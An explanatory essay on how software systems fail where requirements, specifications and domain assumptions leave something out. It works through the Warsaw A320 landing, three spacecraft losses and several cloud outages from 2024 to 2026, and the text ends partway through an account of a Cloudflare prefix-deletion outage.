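# Failures at the gaps between written specifications: why software systems break where requirements were never written down

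## What a specification contains and what it can leave out

A software specification states in writing what a program must do with its inputs and outputs. Even when a program meets its specification in every detail, the system around it can fail because the specification omits something important, such as a condition of the outside world or a fact about another program. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes that most software-related accidents happen this way.

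### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for. Much of its vocabulary for this problem comes from Michael Jackson, a software consultant, and Pamela Zave, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, and it wants anyone who has paid to be able to enter. These are requirements, which are what people need to be true in the world once the system is in use. The zoo's manager can state both of them without mentioning a computer.

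A specification may refer only to events at the boundary between the software and the world. The software that controls the turnstile receives one signal when someone inserts a coin and another when someone pushes the barrier, and it can send signals that lock and unlock the barrier. It has no sensor for a visitor entering the zoo, so the specification can't refer to that event. It would state when to lock and unlock the barrier, given the coins and pushes so far.

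The third kind of statement is a domain assumption, which is something that must be true of the world outside the software for the specification to satisfy the requirement. At the zoo, two such assumptions are that visitors cannot enter without pushing the barrier and that nobody can push it while it is locked. A child who climbs over the barrier gets in without paying, even though the software has met its specification.

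Jackson and Zave did not know what the turnstile would do if the software sent two lock signals in a row. The mechanism might break, ignore the extra signal, or jam. So they gave that condition its own name in the description and asserted nothing about it. An engineer who reads the description can see the gap and ask the manufacturer.

A programmer can work from a specification without knowing anything about the setting where the program will be used, such as a zoo. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, counts this as a practical advantage because people who understand the world and people who understand programs can divide the work. It is also a hazard, because a programmer who receives only a defective specification has nothing to compare it with.

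### The condition "D and S together imply R"

Jackson and Zave tied the three kinds of statement together in one condition, which logicians would write as D, S ⊢ R.

D stands for the domain assumptions (Jackson's own letter is E, for environment). They are claims of fact, true or false whatever the software does. S is the specification, a wish about how the software will behave at its boundary. R is the requirement, a wish about the world. The comma means "and". The argument needs both D and S because correct behaviour at the boundary guarantees nothing about the world without the facts in D. The remaining symbol means that R follows from D and S by reasoning alone. Jackson insisted that this deduction use no further knowledge of the environment. If it needs another fact, that fact is an unlisted domain assumption and belongs in D.

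Zave values the framework partly because it defines what it means to complete requirements work. But the work is complete only relative to D as written. If D is false, even a valid deduction doesn't guarantee that a program meeting S will satisfy R.

*Gathering Requirements*, a set of 2023 lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, lists three ways the scheme can fail: the requirement is wrong; an assumption is missing or false; or the specification is wrong or the program violates it.

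### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

An A320 slows down with ground spoilers (panels on the wings that rise and destroy lift), thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forwards, and wheel brakes. Reverse thrust in flight can be catastrophic, so the aircraft's control system kept the reversers and the ground spoilers locked until the aircraft was on the ground. No sensor detects "on the ground" directly. The designers used the load on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels in its place. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the rules:

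- The ground spoilers, once the crew selected them, extended on either of two conditions. One was enough load to compress the shock-absorbing struts of both main landing gears, at least 6,300 kg for each strut. The other was a wheel speed above 72 knots at both main gears.
- The thrust reversers needed compression of both struts. Wheel speed played no part.
- The wheel brakes followed a separate rule, and worked once the wheels at both gears exceeded 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated. (Elsewhere in its narrative the commission gives 72 knots for the brakes too.)

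The crew had no means of overriding the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

In the formula, R is the requirement that the spoilers and reversers work when the aircraft is on the runway and stay locked when it is in the air. S is the set of thresholds. D is that an aircraft in the air never meets the thresholds and an aircraft on the runway meets them almost at once.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, and flew the approach fast to keep a reserve of speed. They descended through 50 feet at about 159 knots, compared with the recommended 130 for the aircraft's weight. The right main gear touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The nose wheel followed three seconds later, and a second after that the crew set the reverser levers to full. Neither the reversers nor the spoilers deployed at that point. The flight recorder registered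 the left main gear on the ground only at 1,525 metres, nine seconds after the right. The spoilers were fully up two seconds later, and the reversers reached full power at about 1,900 metres. The aircraft ran off the runway at 72 knots.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 149 knots, roughly the speed at which the nose wheel came down, the wings still carried 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight of about 59 tonnes, leaving 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both struts takes 12.6 tonnes. The crew was also holding the right wing low against a crosswind, so the left strut carried less than its share. Leyman calculated that even with the wings level, the system would have waited about four seconds. The tyres slid over about 3 mm of water on the runway without spinning up to speed, so the wheel-speed condition failed as well. The spoilers would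 have reduced lift, but at Warsaw lift was keeping weight off the struts, and the uncompressed struts were keeping the spoilers locked.

So the second half of D failed. For nine seconds, the aircraft was on the runway but did not meet the conditions used to indicate that it was. The software still met S, and nothing deployed in the air.

The accident has become a classroom example, usually in a simplified form. Both Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, and Carnegie Mellon University present a rule under which reverse thrust depends on turning wheels, so a wet runway alone prevents it. According to the commission, the reversers depended only on strut load. Lift delayed them by keeping weight off the struts, while the water affected the spoilers and the brakes. The same term of the formula fails in both versions.

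The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and listed the braking design among the things that had affected the crew's actions. Leyman's calculations suggest that the aircraft's speed mattered more than the false assumption in the braking logic, but that correcting either would have kept the aircraft on the runway. If the system had needed only one main gear and the nose gear on the ground, as on the Airbus A330 and A340, and nothing else had changed, the aircraft would have stopped 2,745 metres from the start of the runway, with 55 metres to spare. (Leyman's discussion gives 2,510 metres, but in the accompanying table that figure also removes the effect of the water.) If the crew had landed within Lufthansa's own limits for speed and tailwind, the struts would have compressed promptly and the aircraft would have stopped at about 2,225 metres.

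The thresholds guarded against a worse accident, in which the system unlocks in the air, and a lower load threshold would make it easier for this to happen. The commission asked Airbus to analyse whether crews could have an emergency override. Leyman had heard informally of a different fix, in which new logic partly reduced lift immediately on touchdown. That would keep the old inference but make it correct more often.

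### Specification errors and implementation errors

An implementation error occurs when software departs from a correct specification. Jackson's example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose failures Jackson attributed to fairly straightforward programming errors. A specification error is a fault in the specification itself, so software that obeys it still does the wrong thing. The Warsaw accident is an example. *Reliability requirements*, O'Reilly's textbook chapter, describes the braking software as having worked to its specification, in a control system without errors.

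The difference matters because the usual way of finding errors is testing, and testing against a specification finds only implementation errors. The tester takes the expected result of each test from the specification. A tester checking the A320's spoiler logic might use an input of 4,500 kg on each strut, wheels turning at 40 knots and spoilers selected. The specification requires the spoilers to stay down, so if they do, the tester records a pass. Yet this is close to what happened at Warsaw. To see the problem, the tester would have to know that an aircraft can be rolling along a runway in that condition, and would have to take the expected result from R. More tests of the same kind would only add more passes. A tester who works from the specification also has no reason to test situations it doesn't cover.

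Easterbrook separates four questions that people tend to confuse: whether the program satisfies the specification, whether the specification satisfies the requirements if the domain assumptions hold, whether the engineers found all the requirements that matter, and whether they found all the relevant facts about the domain. Tests written from the specification cover only the first. An engineer can in principle settle the second by careful reasoning, if everything has been written down precisely enough. The last two require judgement about the world, and two competent people may disagree on the answers.

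Those two questions also have no natural end because, as Jackson pointed out, any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. In Easterbrook's example, mice stow away in the wheel compartments and exercise on the wheels during the flight, which would defeat a rule that relied on turning wheels. Engineers don't design for this case, and probably shouldn't. They have to decide which exceptions are likely or harmful enough to include, so every specification leaves something out.

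### Four ways a needed statement goes missing or unheeded

The formula can show that an assumption was false or absent. It cannot show how that came about, and the remedy depends on the history. Four situations cover most of the ground:

- One team knew the fact but did not pass it on. An investigator can usually find the memo, the test result or the engineer who would have objected.
- Everyone assumed it and nobody wrote it down. People on both sides of an interface, the boundary where two parts of a system exchange data or commands, relied on the same thing and saw no need to mention it.
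- Nobody thought of it. This is the hardest to establish, because the evidence is that no record exists, and records go missing for other reasons.
- Somebody wrote it down, and the people or the program did not follow it.

Warsaw does not fit neatly under one of these. The flight manual set a tailwind limit of 10 knots, but the flight recorder shows 18 at the start of touchdown, and the cockpit instruments displayed the wind during the approach. That rule was written but not followed. The crew's documents also had a gap. Lufthansa's manual let pilots add up to 20 knots to the approach speed in windshear if the landing distance allowed it, but gave them no method for calculating that distance at the higher speed. Airbus's manual allowed only 15. Leyman estimated that the braking logic would work up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, which left a margin of eight knots under Airbus's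 rule and three under Lufthansa's. The commission's findings do not cover what Airbus's engineers knew or discussed when they chose the thresholds, so the history of that assumption remains unresolved.

Failures in which people ignored a written rule make the general claim testable, because they count against it. After any accident, it is easy to write a sentence that would have prevented it and blame the specification for omitting it. By that standard, every failure is a gap in a specification and the claim can't be tested. A fairer test is to look for a sentence, written before the failure, that would have prevented it if people or the program had followed it. If such a sentence exists, the failure counts against the claim. Ordinary implementation errors count against it for the same reason. The tailwind limit at Warsaw is one such sentence. A crew that kept to it would have abandoned the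 landing and gone around, which the commission judged to be still feasible, and the braking thresholds would not have mattered on that approach.

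## Three spacecraft losses and what their specifications said

Documents from before a failure can show whether it would have been prevented by following a written requirement. Official investigators published the relevant parts of these documents for three missions that ended between 1996 and 1999. They found no such requirement for the European rocket Ariane 5 and a clear one for NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. For Mars Polar Lander, they found it in the system requirements but not in the software requirements.

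### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander was due to land near the planet's south pole on 3 December 1999. It turned to enter the atmosphere, which cut off its signal as planned, and controllers never heard from it again. Lockheed Martin Astronautics had built it for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages NASA's Mars programme. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concluded that the software had most probably shut down the landing engines while the lander was still 40 metres above the ground.

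No observation confirms this. To save money, the project had decided not to transmit data during the descent, so the board had to work from the design, the code and ground tests. It listed seven plausible causes and could not rule out the six besides engine shutdown, which included a landing site too rough to survive and a parachute that came down on top of the lander. It still had little doubt about the shutdown, because the tests showed that the triggering signal was almost certain to occur.

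Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or their thrust might overturn the lander. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and the jolt could make a sensor falsely signal touchdown for a few hundredths of a second.

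The program read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two touchdown readings in a row as a touchdown. JPL reports that the false signals in ground tests typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds would never give two readings in a row, one of 20 milliseconds or more always would, and one in between might, depending on when the readings fell. Engineers also unfolded the legs of a similar lander, intended for a 2001 mission, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. One of the three legs gave a long enough signal in the first test, and two did in the second.

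The probable sequence on Mars was this:

1. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres. At least one sensor gave a false signal, and the program set a stored flag for that leg to "touchdown".
2. The signal died away and the sensor read normally again, but nothing in the program cleared the flag.
3. About a minute later the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, and the program enabled touchdown detection. It first checked for faulty sensors by rejecting any that was reading "touchdown" at that moment. The sensor passed, because its false signal was long over.
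4. The program now had a flag set to "touchdown", a sensor that it classed as healthy, and permission to act. It shut down the engines.
5. The lander, already falling at about 13 metres per second, hit the ground at about 22. The planned speed was 2.4.

Programmers on the 2001 mission later corrected the fault with one line of code, which cleared the flag before each new check.

The requirements came in two layers. One document covered the lander as a whole, and engineers derived a software requirements specification from it. JPL printed the two side by side, and in substance they were:

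| System requirements | Software requirements |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before entry so that the load on the processor stays constant | Read the sensors 100 times a second, and be able to check for touchdown whether or not detection is enabled |
| Do not use the sensor data until 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40) | No equivalent |
| Test each sensor before using its data, and disregard any that seems to have failed | When detection is enabled, mark as bad any sensor that shows touchdown on two consecutive readings |
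| Base touchdown on two consecutive readings from one sensor | Signal a landing after two consecutive readings from any one good sensor |

Neither document mentioned the false signal. The altitude rule was meant to guard against faulty sensors and brief false signals, but its text did not include that purpose, and the rule was left out of the software requirements. The program met the literal wording of the software requirements. It signalled a landing after two consecutive readings from a sensor that had passed its check, although the readings were a minute old.

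So a sentence that could have saved the lander did exist, but not in the document where the programmers needed it. It was also open to misreading, because above 40 metres the program only stored a result from the sensors and took no action on it, which a programmer might not have counted as "using" the data. JPL suggests that a systems engineer who heard about the false signals might have thought the altitude rule had already dealt with them.

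Some people on the project had seen the signals in a test of the leg mechanism on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, the software team went through the touchdown code line by line without knowing about the signals. The engineer responsible for the sensors was not at that meeting. JPL suspects that the mechanical engineers did not pass on their results in time. It also suspects that nobody had explained to those engineers how the software used the sensors, in which case they had no reason to think that a few milliseconds mattered.

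The tests missed the fault partly because programmers wrote the unit tests to check the stated software requirements, which omitted the necessary rule. They also tested a sensor that was stuck on. The program rejected it and landed correctly, which gave the engineers some confidence in the logic, but nobody tested a signal that came and went.

The best opportunity came on 4 June 1998, when technicians unfolded the legs of the actual spacecraft with the touchdown code running. The sensors had been wired wrongly because of an error in a drawing, so the software received no signal from them. The technicians found the fault when they pushed up on the footpads and got no response. They corrected the wiring and repeated the push test successfully, but did not unfold the legs again.

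JPL had one more chance to catch the fault shortly before the landing. After Mars Climate Orbiter was lost that September, JPL assembled more than 50 senior specialists to list what could go wrong with the lander. Their list included a premature touchdown signal, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing satisfied them. The fault was found only after the lander was lost, during a test of the 2001 lander. An engineer pressed the button that simulated touchdown too early, released it after noticing the mistake, and was surprised when the engines shut down anyway.

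### Ariane 5

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the engine ignition sequence began, and 30 seconds after lift-off, it veered off course at an altitude of about 3,700 metres and broke up. Investigators recovered both guidance units near the launch pad and read their memories, so the chain of events in the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) is much more certain than the one for Mars Polar Lander.

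The rocket carried two identical inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. One was in use and the other ran as a backup. Their software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the systems' sensors on the launch pad and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this part kept running into the flight so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could resume without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Launch teams had used that feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

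The alignment code calculated horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted the result from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large to convert, and the processor raised an exception, an error that stops a program that has no code to handle it.

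The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting a failure, storing a record of the circumstances and shutting down its processor. The backup unit did this first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit also sent out diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow and the boosters broke away, which triggered the self-destruct system.

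The board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. The rule makes sense for those failures, because when a component breaks in one unit, a healthy backup can take over. Here both units ran the same software and sensed the same motion, so the same number overflowed in both. The board would have preferred the units to keep sending their best estimate of the rocket's orientation.

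The engineers had considered overflow. They aimed to use no more than 80% of the unit's computing capacity, and every added check used some of it. They identified seven variables whose conversion might fail and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including horizontal bias, reasoning that each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory, and the source code gave no reason for leaving the variable unprotected.

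In Jackson and Zave's terms, the domain assumption was that horizontal bias would stay within the 16-bit range for as long as the alignment code ran. This held for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. The project had both the planned trajectory and the limit in the code, which together would have shown that the assumption was false. But the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification, and the specification also omitted the limits of the unit's design. The board gives no reason for the agreement, which Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* calls a "very strange decision".

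The supplier had built what the specification described, including the shutdown. No existing written requirement would have saved the flight if someone had followed it, so Ariane 5 supports the general claim more clearly than Mars Polar Lander does. Several organisations had discussed the conversions and agreed on what to protect, but they recorded their reasoning where an outside reviewer was unlikely to find it. The board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the software, while Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, treats it as a case in system engineering.

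The specification's lack of an Ariane 5 trajectory was also the main reason nobody tested the unit on the ground with simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight. The board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault. Simulations of the complete flight at another site could also have caught it. These were originally meant to include the real units, but in 1992 the project decided to use software models instead, partly because it regarded the units as already fully tested. After the loss, investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the actual trajectory.

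### Mars Climate Orbiter

Mars Climate Orbiter was part of the same programme as Mars Polar Lander and had the same contractor. On 23 September 1999 it fired its engine to go into orbit around Mars, passed behind the planet 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and did not reappear. The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above the surface. Corrected calculations later put the closest approach at 57 kilometres, and the spacecraft could not survive below about 80 kilometres.

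The orbiter used spinning flywheels to control its orientation. It periodically fired small thrusters to slow them down, and each firing also altered its path slightly. Ground software calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to work out the trajectory. The file gave the impulse in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor. The firings were also 10 to 14 times as frequent as the navigators had expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on the spacecraft's single solar array. The errors built up over nine months.

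This time the project had written the requirement down, in a software interface specification that set the file's format and required newton-seconds. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) states that the specification "was not followed". The software aboard the spacecraft did the same calculation in the correct units. Because the requirement was written beforehand, the loss counts against the claim that such failures come from gaps in specifications.

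Leveson cites an article in *IEEE Spectrum* in which James Oberg claims, contrary to NASA, that JPL never specified the units. But the developers, in an explanation Leveson also gives, agreed with NASA that the specification required metric units. They had adapted the program from an earlier mission, Mars Global Surveyor. The new spacecraft had thrusters of a different size, so they replaced the old thruster equation with one from the manufacturer, which used pounds. The old equation had included the factor of 4.45, but no comment in the code mentioned it, and it was lost in the replacement. The developers' agreement with NASA is some evidence that the requirement existed, since they had an interest in denying it.

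Their account does reveal a smaller gap. Nobody had clearly recorded that the old equation converted pounds to newtons, which the next programmer needed to know. A programmer could still have found the error by checking the output against the interface specification, but according to NASA (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers used that document properly. The acceptance test compared the program's output with figures calculated by hand, which contained the same mistake.

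The navigators had signs of trouble for months. Errors in the file format kept them from using the files until April 1999, and within a week they could see that the numbers understated the effect of the firings. They could not easily tell how large the error was, because they could directly measure the spacecraft's velocity only along the line to Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. The spacecraft was also sending back its own correct figures for the firings, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. They raised the discrepancies by email rather than through the project's formal system for reporting problems.

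### Why knowledge stayed out of the specifications

Leveson compared these three losses with two others. In 1999 a Titan rocket with a Centaur upper stage left a Milstar satellite in a useless orbit, and in 1998 controllers lost contact for four months with SOHO, a solar observatory. The technical causes had little in common, but Leveson repeatedly found the same organisational failings, including complacency about software, responsibility spread among groups so that nobody covered the whole, and poor communication between them.

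Complacency helps explain why people disregarded warnings, as with the orbiter's navigation figures. It also made reused software seem safe without fresh analysis, both on Ariane 5 and on the orbiter, where managers accepted the argument that the program was just like Mars Global Surveyor's. It does less to explain why a fact that someone already knew stayed out of a document, which poor communication explains more directly. In all five cases, Leveson writes, one engineering group did not get information that it needed from another. On Mars Polar Lander, the missing information was the result of the leg test. On SOHO, someone changed a command procedure without knowing that an automatic function had to be switched on again each time a particular gyroscope was stopped. That fact had been shared by email but was not in the documentation that the person used.

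Divided responsibility made such omissions harder to notice. Investigators of the Titan loss could find no one in charge of the whole process that produced the rocket's software constants, one of which an engineer had mistyped. (Leveson accepts that this loss, unlike the others, may have been a simple typing error.) On Mars Polar Lander, JPL had only about ten people overseeing the contractor, many key technical areas each depended on a single engineer, and much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods. The review board judged that these conditions had broken down communication between groups and left people too little time to consider the side effects of their decisions.

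The evidence for this pattern is uneven. Leveson relied mostly on official accident reports, and several of them hardly examined how the software was developed. The Ariane report barely covers organisation, apart from a recommendation for clearer cooperation and authority among the partners. All five cases were failures, so the comparison can't show how often projects with the same weaknesses succeed. Mars Pathfinder landed safely in 1997 on a budget far below those of earlier planetary missions, although Mars Polar Lander's budget was only about half of what Pathfinder had cost.

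Leveson's criticism of the documents is better supported, because the investigators quoted or described them. The altitude rule for Mars Polar Lander was written without its reason, so an engineer copying requirements from one document to the other could not see what might happen if it were left out. Leveson adds that industry standards and practices often forbid requirements about what software must not do, although most safety requirements are easiest to express that way. The rule that was lost from the lander's software requirements was one of these prohibitions.

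## Cloud outages where one program assumed something about another

A cloud service consists of many programs that exchange data over a network, and its operator keeps changing those programs while customers use them. One program may rely for years on an unwritten assumption about another, until an unrelated change makes the assumption false. After a serious outage, operators often publish an analysis that describes the interface where the failure began. These analyses are less independent than the spacecraft reports, because the companies are writing about their own failures, and they rarely include the original specifications.

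### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a security program for business computers. On 19 July 2024, the company released an update that made Windows computers crash. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole machine.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company releases new versions of its Falcon program after extensive testing. Between versions, it sends out data files that describe new kinds of attack, so that it can respond quickly without changing the program. Each file contains patterns, which a part of Falcon called the Content Interpreter compares with activity on the computer.

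Every pattern follows a template, which lists the event details the pattern can refer to. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template for attacks that misuse named pipes, which pass data between Windows programs. A definitions file gave this template 21 input fields, and the Content Validator, which checks patterns before release, relied on that file. But the code inside Falcon that called the interpreter supplied only 20 values.

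For five months the mismatch did no harm, because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never had to read the missing value. The people who chose the data for the 12 fixed automated test cases had put a wildcard in that field every time. A separate stress test used a pattern designed to match any value, so it could not reveal the mismatch either. Microsoft's certification tests covered each version of Falcon only with the data files that existed at the time.

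On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which looked for specific content in the 21st field. The validator passed it. When the interpreter tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20, it read memory past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

The validator's designers had assumed that Falcon would supply as many values as the definitions file listed, so the expected number was already in writing. CrowdStrike fixed the mismatch by changing the code to supply 21 values and left the definition alone, which suggests that the definition had been right. Code that followed the file would not have caused the crash. The outage, like the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, therefore counts against the claim that such failures come from gaps in specifications.

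CrowdStrike had no check that the code and the file agreed on the number of fields. It has since added one to the tool that compiles Falcon, where both numbers are available. It also now tests each field with something other than a wildcard and runs every new pattern through the interpreter before release. Previously it did this only for the first pattern for a template and relied on the validator for later ones. New patterns now go out in stages, so a bad one should reach fewer computers.

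### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. For about three hours on 18 November 2025, it returned error pages for much of that traffic, in its worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a database query that did not name the database.

Cloudflare detects bots with a machine learning model that scores how likely a request is to come from an automated program, based on a list of traits called features. Every five minutes, a program built a new file of features and sent it to all of Cloudflare's servers. To build the file, it queried the database system, ClickHouse, for the columns of a table named "http_requests_features".

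ClickHouse spreads its data over many machines. Users query tables in a database called "default", which pass the queries on to tables in another database, "r0", where the data is stored. The query selected columns by table name without specifying a database. It returned a single set of columns only because users could not see descriptions of the tables in "r0".

At 11:05 UTC engineers began making users' existing indirect access to "r0" explicit, so that ClickHouse could apply limits to each user separately. The change also made the descriptions of the tables visible, so the query now returned columns from both databases.

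The software on Cloudflare's servers reserved memory for up to 200 features, well above the roughly 60 the model used, but the new file contained more than 200. (Cloudflare says the number of rows more than doubled, but doubling 60 gives only 120, and it does not explain how the total passed 200.) The code that checked the limit returned an error, the code that called it did not handle the error, and the process stopped.

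Cloudflare acknowledges that people had assumed such a query would list only the columns in "default". The best place to state this assumption was the query itself, where a condition naming the database would have kept the result the same whatever users could see. A note in the documentation would have been weaker protection, because the engineers who changed the permissions would have had to find it and work out which queries it affected.

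Cloudflare had also trusted the feature file because its own software produced it. The company now plans to check such files as strictly as it checks data from customers.

The fault was hard to diagnose because the permissions change reached the ClickHouse machines gradually. The query produced a good or bad file depending on whether the machine it ran on had received the change, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, coincidentally went down at the same time. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place by 14:30.

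### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and many other AWS services depend on it. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to it in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. The DNS entry for DynamoDB in that region still existed, but it contained no addresses.

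AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two kinds of program that maintain DynamoDB's DNS entries. The planner monitors the load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, and regularly writes a new plan for how much traffic each should receive. The enactors apply the plans. An enactor takes the latest plan, checks once that it is newer than the last one applied, and then updates DynamoDB's DNS names one by one. When it has finished, it deletes any plans much older than its own.

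AWS runs three enactors in separate groups of data centres, so that updates can continue if one fails. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained the design in a talk, and Kazuya published an automatic transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. All three enactors do the same work and do not communicate directly. The engineers considered overlapping updates safe because the system would eventually settle into the right state. They also gave each DNS name a lock that let only one enactor change it at a time, mainly to make the system easier to reason about. They decided against a single lock for all the names because it would have made the system more complicated.

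On 19 October the enactors' work overlapped like this:

1. Enactor A took a plan, checked that it was newer than the last one applied, and started work. It had to retry its updates to several names and fell far behind.
2. The planner kept producing new plans. Enactor B took one of the newest and quickly applied it to every name.
3. Enactor B began its clean-up, looking for plans much older than its own.
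4. Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main name in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had made its only check long before.
5. Enactor B deleted the old plan. Because that plan was now in use, all its addresses disappeared from the DNS entry.
6. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state in which no enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

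The design depended on an enactor finishing with a plan before the plan was old enough for another enactor to delete. The clean-up specification could have removed the need for this assumption about timing by requiring enactors to check that a plan was not in use before deleting it.

Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, tested a simplified version of the design with Spin, a program that explores every order in which steps can occur. Younas first gave Spin a fairly complicated rule, then found a simpler one while rereading AWS's account: the plan in use must never be deleted. Spin found violations of both rules. In its example, the faster enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2. The slower enactor then applies plan 3, and the faster one resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3, which is now in use. Younas acknowledges the benefit of hindsight,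 which was considerable because AWS had already described both the rule and how it failed.

Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, had ChatGPT translate Younas's model into TLA+, another language for describing such systems. The translation treated all of an enactor's work on a plan as a single uninterruptible step, so the failure could not occur. The failure appeared once Demirbas split that work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. So an engineer who assumed that enactors finish promptly might have built that assumption into a model and found nothing wrong.

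The assumption had held partly because enactors normally finished promptly, but the design had also changed. Lorin Hochstein, who writes a blog about software failures, summarised Howard's talk in *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025). AWS built its own TLA+ model after the outage and found that small later changes had introduced the fault, which was not in the original design. Hochstein points out that a model built when AWS first designed the system would not have revealed the problem unless AWS had updated and rechecked it after each change.

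Engineers had restored DynamoDB's DNS entries by 2:25 am, but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 pm. Much of it came from overload as other services tried to catch up, but some involved further assumptions about what another program would do. The system that checks the health of AWS's network load balancers put new servers into use before their network settings had arrived, so its checks sometimes failed on working equipment. AWS had also designed its customer support site to bypass a program that supplied account information if that program failed to respond properly. That night the program returned invalid answers, which the site accepted, and legitimate customers were locked out.

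### Outages in 2026

An outage at Cloudflare on 8 January 2026 involved a gap in a public standard. The company runs 1.1.1.1, a free DNS service. Its programmers had changed some code to save memory, which had the side effect of reordering the records in some replies.

The name of a website is often an alias for another name. If someone looks up www.example.com, the reply may contain one record stating that this is an alias for cdn.example.com, and another giving the address of cdn.example.com. Cloudflare had always put the alias record first, but the new code put it last. Some programs read a reply only once, from top to bottom. If the address comes first, such a program skips it, because it is still looking for www.example.com and the address belongs to cdn.example.com. It then reads the alias record and starts looking for cdn.example.com, but it has already passed the address, so it finds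 none.

*What came first* (Neuteboom, 2026) reports this behaviour in glibc, a library that Linux programs commonly use to look up names. Three models of Cisco network switch fared worse, restarting repeatedly. Most other software had no trouble because it collects all the records before following any aliases.

The relevant standard, from 1987, describes a reply as the answer, "possibly preface by one or more" alias records. This can mean that aliases must come first, or merely that they may be present. Cloudflare's programmers originally followed the first reading, but they wrote no test to preserve the order because the text did not clearly require it. Neuteboom also believes that the standard does not require any particular order. Cloudflare has gone back to putting aliases first and has proposed a new standard that would require this. A participant in *Cloudflare CNAME ordering issue?*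 (2026), a discussion on a mailing list for DNS operators, wrote that the proposal revived a related draft from 2015, so someone had probably noticed at least part of the problem by then.

On 20 February 2026 a new clean-up program at Cloudflare began deleting customers' prefixes, the blocks of internet addresses that some customers bring with them and Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet. The program was supposed to remove only prefixes that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) shows the code for both the clean-up program and the server it called. The program requested a list of prefixes and included the parameter "pending_delete" without a value. The server returned only the prefixes awaiting deletion if "pending_delete" had a value, and otherwise returned all prefixes. The clean-up program treated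 everything on the list as due for deletion.

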